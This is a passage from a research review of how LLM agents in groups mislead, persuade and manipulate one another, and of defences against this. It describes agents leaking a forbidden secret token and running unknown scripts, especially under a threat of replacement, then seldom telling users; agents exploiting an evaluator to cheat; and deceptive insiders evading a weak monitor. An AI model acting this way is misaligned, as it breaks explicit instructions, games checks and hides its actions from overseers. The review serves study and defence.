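Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, gave one agent in a group of three a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. After each round they reminded it to keep that answer, so that the others could not persuade it to change. Each debate lasted three rounds, including the first answers, and ended in a majority vote. They used 100 questions from each of four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

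The researchers measured the adversary's persuasive power as two changes between the first round and the last:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \text{Acc}_{\text{last}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{first}} \qquad \Delta\text{Agr} = \text{Agr}_{\text{last}} - \text{Agr}_{\text{first}}$$

Here Acc is the share of questions that the majority gets right, and Agr is the share of the other agents' answers that match the adversary's. For example, two other agents answering 100 questions each give 200 answers. If 30 of these match the adversary's at first and 110 do at the end, agreement has risen from 15% to 55%, or by 40 points. A persuasive adversary should lower accuracy and raise agreement. The table gives the range over the four tests, in percentage points.

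| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 to −20.0 | +27.5 to +40.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 to −12.2 | +32.9 to +42.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 to −9.2 | +17.7 to +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 to −8.6 | +9.8 to +23.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 to +8.8 | −10.4 to −4.7 |

The adversary's wrong answer counts in both the first and last votes, so these changes reflect what the other agents did after reading its messages. Amayuelas and colleagues also report that an adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%. That range appears to come from comparing groups with and without an adversary, so it also includes the effect of the adversary's own vote.

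Neither change is enough by itself. On average, agreement rose more on Llama than on GPT-3.5, but accuracy fell less. This may be because an agent that was already wrong and switches to the adversary's answer raises agreement without lowering the group's accuracy.

When all the agents ran on GPT-4o, the others moved away from the adversary. This could be because GPT-4o argues badly for falsehoods or because it is good at resisting them. Ko and colleagues found that GPT-4o peers could mislead other models, which makes the second explanation more likely. But GPT-4o often gave in to its peers in Hao and colleagues' tests, mainly when few or none of them shared its answer, whereas here an honest agent usually had another honest agent on its side.

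Amayuelas and colleagues also tried to strengthen the adversary, by having it choose the most convincing of several drafts or by giving it background reading. When GPT-4o answered the questions about misconceptions, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with the original adversary and fell by 5.0 points with the one that chose among drafts, but agreement with the adversary still fell. With the background reading, agreement rose by 2.5 points and accuracy hardly changed. These differences amount to a few questions in a hundred, so they don't establish that either method works.

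Larger groups and longer debates gave little protection. One vote counts for less in a larger group, so the adversary probably did much of the damage there by persuading other agents. Its messages fail the truth test, one of the two tests for manipulation, because it argued for an answer that the researchers had chosen for being wrong. The researchers didn't test the same answer in neutral wording, so the experiment can't show how much the rhetoric added.

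### Skill, persuasiveness and resistance to bad advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that can solve a problem alone notices when another agent gives it bad advice about that problem. The study used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. One model played and another advised it, on ten puzzles with two boxes each. The player had twice as many moves as the shortest solution needed.

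A planning program gave the advisor the correct solution, so the advisor's success at persuasion didn't depend on its skill at the puzzle. Some advisors had instructions to help the player, and others to lead it into a dead end or make it waste moves. In one version the player knew that the advisor might be trying to mislead it, and in the other it knew only that the advice might or might not be useful.

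The researchers scored each player's vigilance, its ability to follow good advice and ignore bad advice. A player gets +1 for each puzzle where it does so and −1 for each where it does the reverse. They leave out cases in which the advice could have made no visible difference, then take the average. For misleading advice on puzzles that the player can solve alone, the score is

$$V = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{failed}}{\text{solved} + \text{failed}}$$

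GPT-5 scored 0.76, which corresponds to 44 solved games out of 50. Grok 4 Fast scored −0.52, or 12 out of 50. In the table below, the two columns for games with misleading advice show the published scores converted this way. The last column shows how often each model, as a misleading advisor, made a player fail a puzzle the player had solved alone.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with misleading advice | Same, after a warning | Success at misleading others |
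|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 88% | 98% | 73% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 24% | 44% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 26% | 68% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 30% | 32% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 16% | 18% | 43% |

Grok 4 Fast was almost as good at the puzzles as GPT-5, but it failed three quarters of them when an advisor misled it. Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill, persuasiveness and vigilance are separate abilities. They found no statistical link between skill and either of the others, but they tested only five models and could easily have missed one, and GPT-5 came first on all three. Grok 4 Fast's result is enough to support the safer conclusion that skill does not guarantee vigilance. A model's test scores are therefore a poor reason to trust it in a group where another agent might be lying.

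The warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal but barely helped DeepSeek-R1. It may also have a drawback that the experiment could not detect, because the warned players never got good advice. A warned player might ignore everyone, as GPT-5 nearly did in Vijjini and colleagues' status experiment after being told to avoid authority bias.

When a misleading advisor made players fail puzzles they could solve alone, the players generally reasoned less, using fewer tokens than they had alone. When they resisted the advice, they used more. The misled players seem to have followed the advisor's plan instead of working out their own. A drop in reasoning would be hard to use to detect misleading advice, though, because most players also reasoned less when the advice was good.

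The persuasion scores partly reflect how willing each model was to mislead. All five models followed the instruction to mislead at least some of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4 often gave correct hints anyway, which would lower its score however persuasive it was. An experimenter can establish that those hints pass the test for truth and the misleading advice fails it by comparing each message with the solution in the advisor's prompt. The player couldn't see that solution, but it could have checked any advice against the board. In many real decisions, a colleague holds the only copy of the evidence, so even a vigilant agent might have no way to check the colleague's advice.

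### Quiet werewolves

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent with a hidden aim can be more dangerous when it is accommodating than when it argues forcefully. The researchers first gave each model a questionnaire about decisions in six areas, such as negotiation and public communication. Higher scores indicate more assertive ("persuasive") answers, and lower scores more accommodating ("compliant") ones.

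The scores ranged only from 86.0 for GLM 4 to 94.6 for Kimi K2. They were stable when the researchers repeated the questionnaire, so the differences are probably real. But a "compliant" model was only slightly less assertive than the others. The human participants generally scored lower than the models.

The models then played Werewolf in groups of eight. Each group had two werewolves, who knew each other, four ordinary villagers, a seer and a witch. The seer could check one player's role each night, and the witch had one antidote and one dose of poison. When the researchers assigned roles at random, the more persuasive models won between 40% and 51% of their games and the more compliant ones between 54% and 57%. Each model played 72 games, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way, and only the lowest and highest win rates clearly differ.

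Next, He and colleagues fixed the roles in six arrangements and played 20 games of each. The table shows which companies' models held the important roles. The other four models in each game were villagers. The line-up in the table follows from matching the published accuracy figures for each role with those for each company.

| Werewolves | Seer and witch | Games the werewolves won |
|---|---|---|
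| OpenAI (both) | Zhipu, ByteDance | 10% |
| OpenAI (both) | Google, Alibaba | 10% |
| Google, Alibaba | OpenAI (both) | 25% |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek | Zhipu, ByteDance | 45% |
| Zhipu, ByteDance | OpenAI (both) | 45% |
| Zhipu, ByteDance | Anthropic, DeepSeek | 20% |

OpenAI's and Google's models were near the persuasive end of the scale, and Zhipu's and ByteDance's were at the compliant end. He and colleagues also classify Anthropic's and DeepSeek's werewolves as leaning compliant. They conclude that honest groups did worst when compliant models were the hidden adversaries. They attribute this to assertive werewolves attracting attention when they accuse others and defend themselves, while compliant ones blend in. In line with this, the honest players identified roles correctly 47% and 54% of the time in the two arrangements where the werewolves won most, and 72% and 73% in the two where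 they won least.

The last row of the table weakens this conclusion. Zhipu's and ByteDance's models were the werewolves there too, but they won only 20% of the games. The honest side was different, with Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models as seer and witch and OpenAI's as villagers. The most striking contrast, 10% against 45%, comes partly from arrangements in which OpenAI's models and the two compliant ones swapped places, which changed who was hiding and who was investigating at the same time.

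A fairer comparison keeps Zhipu's and ByteDance's models as seer and witch. OpenAI's werewolves then won 10% of the games, and Anthropic's and DeepSeek's won 45%. This suggests that the choice of werewolves matters, but assertiveness may not be the reason. The OpenAI models named in the questionnaire results are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and older models may be worse at hiding.

Each arrangement was also played only 20 times, so nine wins are compatible with a true win rate of about 26% to 66%, and two wins with a rate of about 3% to 30%. When one person joined seven agents as a werewolf, the werewolves won 8 of 10 games. According to He and colleagues, this is consistent with their account because people scored as more compliant. However, people differ from these models in many other ways.

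If the effect is real, it probably comes from what compliant werewolves say or leave out rather than from their tone, since Li and colleagues found that rewording a player's messages in Werewolf hardly affected how much others trusted it. The two tests for manipulation also have trouble with a quiet werewolf. The test for truth can detect a werewolf that claims to be a villager, but one that only agrees with player 3's accusation, when player 3 is honestly mistaken, has said almost nothing a reader could mark as false. It still deceives the group, because it knows who the werewolves are and helps the others toward the wrong answer. As with the supplier's missing deliveries, detecting this requires comparing the message with everything the sender knew.

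### A secret token as the price of help

An agent can also get what it wants by offering something in return. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes how the company AE Studio had coding agents repair a broken pricing service. The agents held a secret token, a kind of password, and had explicit instructions not to share it. They could also use a forum where 24 other agents had the solution. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026), the forum's agents would help only if the newcomer revealed its token and ran an unfamiliar script.

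Over 181 trials, the agents posted the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary help forum. The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents without this threat. Because the threat came from the researchers and not the forum, the result shows that the task itself can make agents more likely to accept a bad offer.

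Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* gives more detail, including several reasons for caution. The test was part of an internal hackathon, and its 181 trials covered nine models. Most of the leaked tokens came from models by two developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so the overall 15% depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Google's and Anthropic's content filters cut short the trials of their models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, which is reassuring, but a model that leaks in 5% of trials would still have about an 8% chance of no leaks in 50.

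The comparison with the ordinary forum is also hard to interpret. If nobody on that forum asked for the token, the gap between 2% and 15% mostly shows that agents share a secret more often when someone asks for it. To show that a group has extra influence, the experiment would need a third condition in which a single agent makes the same demand and offers the same help, and the press accounts don't mention one.

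In another 49 runs, the researchers did not tell the agents about the forum directly, but 80% of the agents still opened it and 59% signed up. Only three posted the token and five ran the script. A few agents will therefore find and act on such an offer without being told about it directly, but these numbers are too small to give a useful rate.

The agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, 8 volunteered this to their users, and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. (Fifteen percent of 181 is only 27, so the 43 must include agents from other runs.) Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. A direct question at the end of a task is therefore an easy check, at least for agents with nothing to gain by lying, but it comes too late to protect the secret. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, recommends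 keeping secrets where the agent cannot read them.

These results seem to conflict with Check Point's, where an agent became less likely to open a forbidden folder when a teammate that had helped it asked for a favour in return. That agent had already received the help, so it lost nothing by refusing, whereas an agent that refused on AE Studio's forum had to manage without the solution.

The forum's demand is difficult to judge by the two tests, because it could pass both and still get an agent to break an explicit instruction. The forum did hold the solution, so its offer was true, and a plainly worded offer might have worked just as well. The tests suit claims better than offers, because an offer changes what the receiver can gain but not necessarily what it believes. One can still call the demand manipulative because it exploited a weakness in how the agents weighed finishing the task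 against keeping a secret. The script is a clearer case, because the forum's agents deceived the newcomers if they presented it as ordinary setup when it was something else.

### From planted adversaries to deployed agents

Researchers planted the hostile agents in all of these experiments. The advisors in Robinson and colleagues' experiment lied because they were prompted to, and werewolves lie because the game requires it. The experiments therefore show that agents can mislead a group, but we can't use them to estimate how often deployed agents that are supposed to help their group will work against it.

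The best reply is that these experiments measure how the receivers respond, and nobody instructed the receivers to give in. If $p$ is the probability that a group contains an adversarial agent, and $d$ is the probability that such an agent changes the decision, then the chance that an adversary changes a given decision is $p \times d$. The experiments provide estimates of $d$ but not of $p$. If one group in a thousand contains an adversary, and adversaries change 30% of decisions in their groups, then they change 3 decisions in 10,000 overall, which may be tolerable. But an attacker who can place an agent in a group also chooses the group, and for that group $p$ is 1, however well deployed agents behave on average. This matters most where agents from different organisations share a channel, since each organisation writes its own agent's instructions and could train the agent to mislead.

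Deployed agents have also adopted aims that their developers did not intend. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. They shared a public board, private messages and a library where every agent could see all successful submissions. One agent found a way to exploit the system that evaluated their work, and cheating emerged in the group without outside intervention. This case resembles the experiments more closely than most incidents do, because some agents pursued a goal that conflicted with the group's task while others did not.

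In the Hugging Face attack, the agents concealed their aim from OpenAI more than from one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent created the message board and later handed its work to a successor that had a larger computing budget and assigned jobs to the rest. The group recruited agents that had already seen forbidden answers or were near the end of their runs, and some agents risked their own chance of success to help the others. So agents persuaded one another to act against their own assigned goals, with no researcher telling them to. But the great majority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined the board, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had found it.

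The Cooperative AI Foundation lists two more incidents. In one, agents made by Anthropic coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious software. In the other, a hacking group divided a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get around safeguards. People set the aim in the hacking case, so it is an example of the attacker who chooses $p$ and not evidence that agents turn hostile on their own.

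Incidents like these show that $p$ is above zero, but not how large it is, because nobody has counted the groups in which nothing went wrong. The estimates of $d$ also may not apply to these incidents. An adversary in an experiment defends one wrong answer from the first round to the last. An agent that drifts into cheating might believe part of what it tells the others, or might mention its discovery once and let them draw their own conclusions, so its messages could be more or less persuasive than those of a scripted adversary.

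The receivers can also do more outside the laboratory. In the DeepMind group, other agents eventually challenged the cheating, again without outside intervention. They could object on a board and report grievances through an endpoint, although nobody actively monitored the endpoint. The agents in Amayuelas and colleagues' debates could only read the adversary's argument and answer again, and its vote counted in the final round whatever they thought of it.

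## Making agents' messages more reliable

Developers can change how a group of agents turns answers into a decision, how each agent treats what it reads, and what a message must contain. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards but only proposed others.

### Voting, consensus and first answers

Kaesberg and colleagues' experiment compared seven decision rules using Llama 3 8B agents. Three of the rules required agreement from a majority, two thirds or everyone. The other four were votes in which each agent chose one answer, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked. Voting came out 13.2 percentage points ahead on reasoning tasks, and consensus 2.8 points ahead on knowledge tasks. Each figure is an average over three tests with quite different results:

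| Test | One agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist questions (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multistep reasoning (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

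The advantage of voting comes almost entirely from the reading test and the murder mysteries. The averages for voting leave out approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents tended to approve everything. Consensus did better than voting on reading questions that the text did not answer, and its results improved as the required level of agreement rose. Consensus may therefore suit decisions in which a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

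Groups that voted also talked for longer, averaging 3.38 rounds, more than twice as many as groups that had to agree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. But longer discussion is unlikely to be what helped the voters. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten, accuracy on StrategyQA tended to fall slightly as rounds increased, while adding agents raised it slightly.

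Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether a group should talk before voting. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both common-sense and general-knowledge questions and rose by 0.3 points on school mathematics. The largest drop was on general knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The group of three GPT agents changed by less than a point on every test.

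In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Some might have changed their answers even without peers, since the prompt asked each agent for "an updated answer" and the study had no solo control to rule this out. The models were also fairly weak. Batra and colleagues and Hao and colleagues mostly used stronger models and found small gains after debate. Whether debate helps evidently depends on the models and the task, so a group's designers need to test it.

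Recording each agent's first answer before discussion makes that test possible, because it shows what the group would have decided without talking and which agents later changed their answers. Drafting independently can also improve the answers. In Kaesberg and colleagues' default setup, agents often just polished the first speaker's solution. Having every agent draft a solution first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by a reported 3.3 points, although the averages in the same table imply 4.5. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points in a stricter version, where agents saw one another's solutions from the previous turn but could not otherwise communicate.

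Hiding the answers and sharing only the reasoning had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy by 6.4 points and making the agents' answers more alike. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that reasoning without the final line still carries much of a message's influence. The first answers are best kept private, because an agent that has to defend a stated position may never change it, like the jurors in Ersoz's experiment.

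A group can also ask an agent to review the final answer. Kaesberg and colleagues found that reviewers challenged the answer less often when they could read the discussion, with a drop of 60% on StrategyQA. Reviewers challenged 75% of the wrong answers the researchers had planted, but the answers they proposed instead were no better than the group's, and slightly worse on reasoning tasks. A reviewer that hasn't read the discussion therefore seems more useful for deciding when to call in a person or run a check than for correcting the answer.

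### Instructions and belief records

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt, but the results are mixed. Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximise their total payoff, with one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as they did without the instruction, and in many cases more often. A likely reason is that the instruction gives an agent a motive to be right but no new way to tell who is right. An agent that believes its peers are better informed would maximise its payoff by following them. Kaesberg and colleagues instructed agents to assess earlier answers critically, which made the answers more varied but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

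*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger benefits. In its experiments, groups of agents supported a false answer to a question that another agent had already answered alone. In one version, the group had assigned roles, including an expert, a member who supplied invented details, and a doubter who eventually gave in. When they replied within that conversation, the 13 models tested gave up between 31% (GPT-5) and 99% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers. Prompts that told the agent to scrutinise sources or rely on what it knew, together with a form of additional training, reduced the effect by 74.4% on average.

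However, the peers in this experiment were always wrong, so an agent that ignored everybody would have scored perfectly. The reduction therefore can't show whether the protected agents still listened to good arguments.

A belief record gives an agent an explicit position to start from. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, added a list of statements to each agent's prompt, with a strength from 1 to 5 for each, and told the agent how open-minded to be. They describe the intended updating with a simple equation:

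$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

Here $v$ is the strength of a belief before an argument, $v'$ its strength afterwards, $a$ the force of the argument and $\lambda$ the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. The researchers prompted the model to estimate $v'$ itself instead of calculating it for the agents.

The equation also shows that the method is limited, because raising $\lambda$ makes an agent more receptive to bad arguments as well as good ones. If a good argument would push a belief up by 2 and an equally forceful bad one would push it down by 2, an agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ moves only half as far in each case, one point up or one point down. The agents behaved much like this on 46 ethical cases, where higher open-mindedness produced more changes both toward the better-supported view and away from it.

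In all three models, a persuader was also more effective when its own record strongly supported what it was arguing. Using several opponents instead of one had no consistent effect, although Bilgin and colleagues count the results as support for their hypothesis about peer pressure. On academic questions, three opponents changed fewer beliefs than one did (15.0% compared with 18.4% on Llama-3.3, and 0.6% compared with 3.2% on GPT-4o-mini). On the ethical cases, going from one opponent to four raised the rate on Phi-4 from 35% to 47% but lowered it on Llama-3.3 from 15% to 8%. Every target also had a record at full strength, so there was no comparison with agents that had no record.

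A record's more practical benefit may be to make changes visible. If an agent's stated strength falls from 5 to 2 after one message, a designer knows which message to check.

### Filters and training against an insider

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained insider with a hidden aim sharply lowered the accuracy of a group debating academic questions. The insider had no vote in the final decision, so it could lower accuracy only by persuading the three honest agents. The researchers then gave these agents one of three filters adapted from earlier work, or trained them to resist. The table shows the share of honest agents that ended with the right answer.

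| Defence | No insider | With the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Ignore the dissenter whose answer has the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Ignore peers less confident than oneself | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Ignore one reply if a verifier rates it below one's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Train the honest agents | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The best filter recovered almost half of the lost accuracy. It filters by popularity, though, so it would hide a lone dissenter that was right as readily as one that was lying. It barely reduced accuracy in debates without an insider, perhaps because lone dissenters there were rarely both right and persuasive.

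The confidence filter did worst, even though agents could not simply claim to be confident. The researchers calculated each agent's confidence from the probability that its model gave to the chosen answer. The insider's answer was also fixed in advance, which typically made its measured confidence low and should have made it easier to filter out.

Filters can also harm a group that nobody is attacking. In a second task, agents on a number line tried to gather at one position within ten rounds. With no insider present, the verifier cut the share of groups that succeeded from 45.8% to 25.1%, while the confidence filter raised it to 71.5%. The verifier also required 12 extra model calls per round. With the insider present, the confidence filter made almost no difference (13.8% compared with 14.0%).

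Limiting which agents can communicate with each other is another possible defence. In a six-agent version of this task, an insider in direct contact with everyone lowered the success rate by about 21 or 22 points. An insider in contact with two agents lowered it by 9 or 10 points, and one in contact with a single agent had no harmful effect. But honest agents in sparse networks often failed to coordinate anyway, so the restriction also blocks useful messages.

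A monitor that read the debates offered little protection. It identified the insider in 13.0% of them, and in debates without an insider it accused an honest agent 20.5% of the time.

Training worked far better than any of these. For each point where an honest agent had read the insider's messages, Ju, Sun and colleagues looked up what that agent had answered at the same point in a debate without the insider. They then sampled several new replies to the insider's messages and trained the model to prefer those that matched that answer. The training never supplied the correct answer. It also did not simply teach agents to keep their first answers, because an agent in the debate without the insider might have changed its mind after hearing honest peers.

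The trained agents had practised against an earlier version of the insider, but they also resisted a persuader from another research group. Their accuracy against that persuader was 68.1%, compared with 42.8% for untrained agents. This is the strongest result for any safeguard discussed here, but the researchers did not retrain the insider to get around the new defence, as a real attacker would try to do. The honest agents also all ran on one model, and the training and test debates came from the same set of questions. A new attack on a different task could therefore be considerably more successful.

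### Records, probes and structured claims

*Belief Cascades* studied influence using records of which agents had read each claim, but nobody seems to have tested these exposure records as a safeguard. If a figure turns out to be wrong, the system could use the records to find every agent that read it, including those that saw only a relayed version, and ask them to decide again without it. This would require storage and would reduce privacy somewhat when agents from different companies share a channel.

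Belief probes are also mainly a research tool. *Belief Cascades* showed that they can reveal changes in agents' beliefs that don't appear in their messages, but probing requires asking every agent an extra question in every round. A group could use the probes to decide when to pause, such as when several agents' beliefs shift sharply after one unverified message.

Agents can also lose fewer right answers when they are questioned outside the group conversation. Xu and colleagues repeated some questions later, giving the agent only a summary of what the group had concluded. In groups without assigned roles, GPT-5 gave up 27.4% of its right answers during the conversation but only 3.0% when it answered from the summary. The loss was smaller with the summary for 12 of the 13 models, though the reduction was usually much less than GPT-5's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss grew from 61.7% to 85.1%. Asking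 again outside the conversation could therefore be a simple check for some models, but the check itself needs testing because a summary can also leave out the evidence that justified a change.

When a question has no answer key, designers can still examine how the discussion went. Pitre and colleagues calculated four measures from agents' stances and a model's ratings of their reasoning:

- *Engagement* is how much agents change their stances, with more weight for well-reasoned changes.
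- *Responsiveness* is how often those changes bring them closer to the rest of the group.
- *Influence asymmetry* is how far the movement concentrates around one agent's earlier stance.
- *Balance* is whether disagreement shrinks gradually, without a sudden collapse or repeated reversals.

If agents moved toward one member's position eight times and toward the positions of two others once each, influence asymmetry would be 0.42, where 0 means equal influence and 1 means that one agent had all of it.

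Human readers compared pairs of debates about politics or city planning and chose the one with the better discussion. The average of the four measures matched their choice in 70 to 75% of cases, compared with 56 to 63% for an ordinary model judge. Whether the agents had agreed predicted the readers' choice little better than chance. On academic questions where the majority was wrong at first, groups with high scores reached the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for groups with low scores.

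That last difference is partly due to how the measures are defined. A group can hardly recover from a wrong majority unless agents change their answers, and changing answers raises the engagement score. Moving toward the group also raises the responsiveness score, so an agent that conforms and then writes a good justification scores well. On several measures, accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest scores. These measures are better suited to finding discussions for closer review than to certifying good ones.

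A structured claim would go further by requiring an agent to fill in fixed fields, such as its evidence, its confidence and whether anyone can undo the proposed action. This is a proposal, and there seem to be no controlled tests of the whole format. An agent that wanted to stop the software patch by writing "there is no going back" would also have to list each consequence, what reversing it would take, and the record that shows whether a rollback exists.

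A dishonest agent can also fill in a form, so the evidence field helps only if a colleague or a program opens the record and checks it. Stated confidence is even less reliable, because an agent can claim any number, and the insider experiment showed that even measured confidence is a poor filter. Fixed fields might also discourage useful messages that don't fit them, such as a vague but justified suspicion. Their clearest benefit could be to keep facts from being lost as agents summarise one another, since a program can copy a field unchanged from round to round. An experiment could test this by giving agents the same facts in free text and in fields, then counting how many remain in each format after the agents summarise them.

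### What communication standards verify

Agents from different companies also need a shared way to exchange messages. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets them find one another and hand over tasks. It relies on ordinary web security, with encrypted connections and credentials that show which account is making a request. An agent can also publish a signed description of its abilities.

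These mechanisms help establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but they do not check whether it is true. A verified agent can send a false delivery record, and a signed description of an agent can exaggerate its abilities. Protection against tampering also ends when a relay paraphrases the message, because the credentials then authenticate the relay's version and not the original claim.

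A stable identity would still be useful because it would let a system attach real past results to each sender and make it harder for a liar to start again under a new name. Batra and colleagues found that a described track record influenced agents more than a title did, but their agents could not check whether the record was true. A stable identity would not expose an agent that builds a good record and then lies once when the stakes are high.

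### Blocking bad arguments while admitting good ones

Several methods of training agents to resist manipulation risk making them reject valid corrections too. In the training examples in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), someone argues persuasively for a wrong answer, and the model names the tactic and keeps the right answer. A model that sees only such examples could learn to treat every argument as a trick. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for keeping its stance on topics it strongly supports or opposes, which would reward it even when that stance is wrong. Xu and colleagues report that an agent trained only to resist also rejected correct guidance, and they favour training on both misleading and correct guidance.

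The agents that Ju, Sun and colleagues trained became slightly more accurate in debates without an insider, which suggests that the training did not ruin ordinary discussion. But most of the honest agents' answers were right anyway, and the researchers did not separately report how often a trained agent with a wrong answer accepted a peer's correction.

Two rates would show this. The harmful revision rate $h$ is the share of agents with a right answer that give it up after a bad argument. The beneficial revision rate $b$ is the share of agents with a wrong answer that correct it after a good one. Both need a solo control. Suppose every agent with a right answer meets a bad argument and every agent with a wrong answer meets a good one. If a share $s$ start out right, the share that end up right is

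$$s(1-h) + (1-s)\,b$$

The rates in this table are invented to show how the same safeguard can look good on one test and bad on another.

| Safeguard | $h$ | $b$ | Right at the end if 70% start right | Right at the end if 30% start right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 64% | 56% |
| Halves both rates | 15% | 25% | 67% | 43% |
| Agents never yield | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Blocks mostly bad arguments | 10% | 40% | 75% | 55% |

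Even agents that never change their answers appear to do better on the easier test, but they lose almost half of the right answers on the harder one. Only the last safeguard does well on the easier test without losing much on the harder one, because it widens the gap between $b$ and $h$ from 20 points to 30. If a report gives only accuracy under attack, readers cannot distinguish this safeguard from never changing answers.

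*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) measures how often peers mislead models and how often they correct them. Models first answered alone and then saw the answers of six simulated peers. Compared with a mixed group of peers, unanimously wrong peers increased harmful revisions much more than unanimously right peers increased beneficial ones. The baseline may explain part of this gap, since the right answers in a mixed group could already have corrected some models. If the asymmetry holds up, safeguards can help more by blocking bad arguments than by encouraging agents to listen, at least while most agents start out right.

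A fair test would also include a lone agent that is right against a majority, because popularity filters are most likely to fail in that case. It would let the attacker adapt to the safeguard and would pair true and false versions of the same claim, such as a warning that nobody can undo a patch. Errors should count in proportion to the harm they do. In the earlier patch example, ignoring a true warning did five times as much harm as believing a false one, so a safeguard that blocked three false warnings for every true one would still leave the group worse off.
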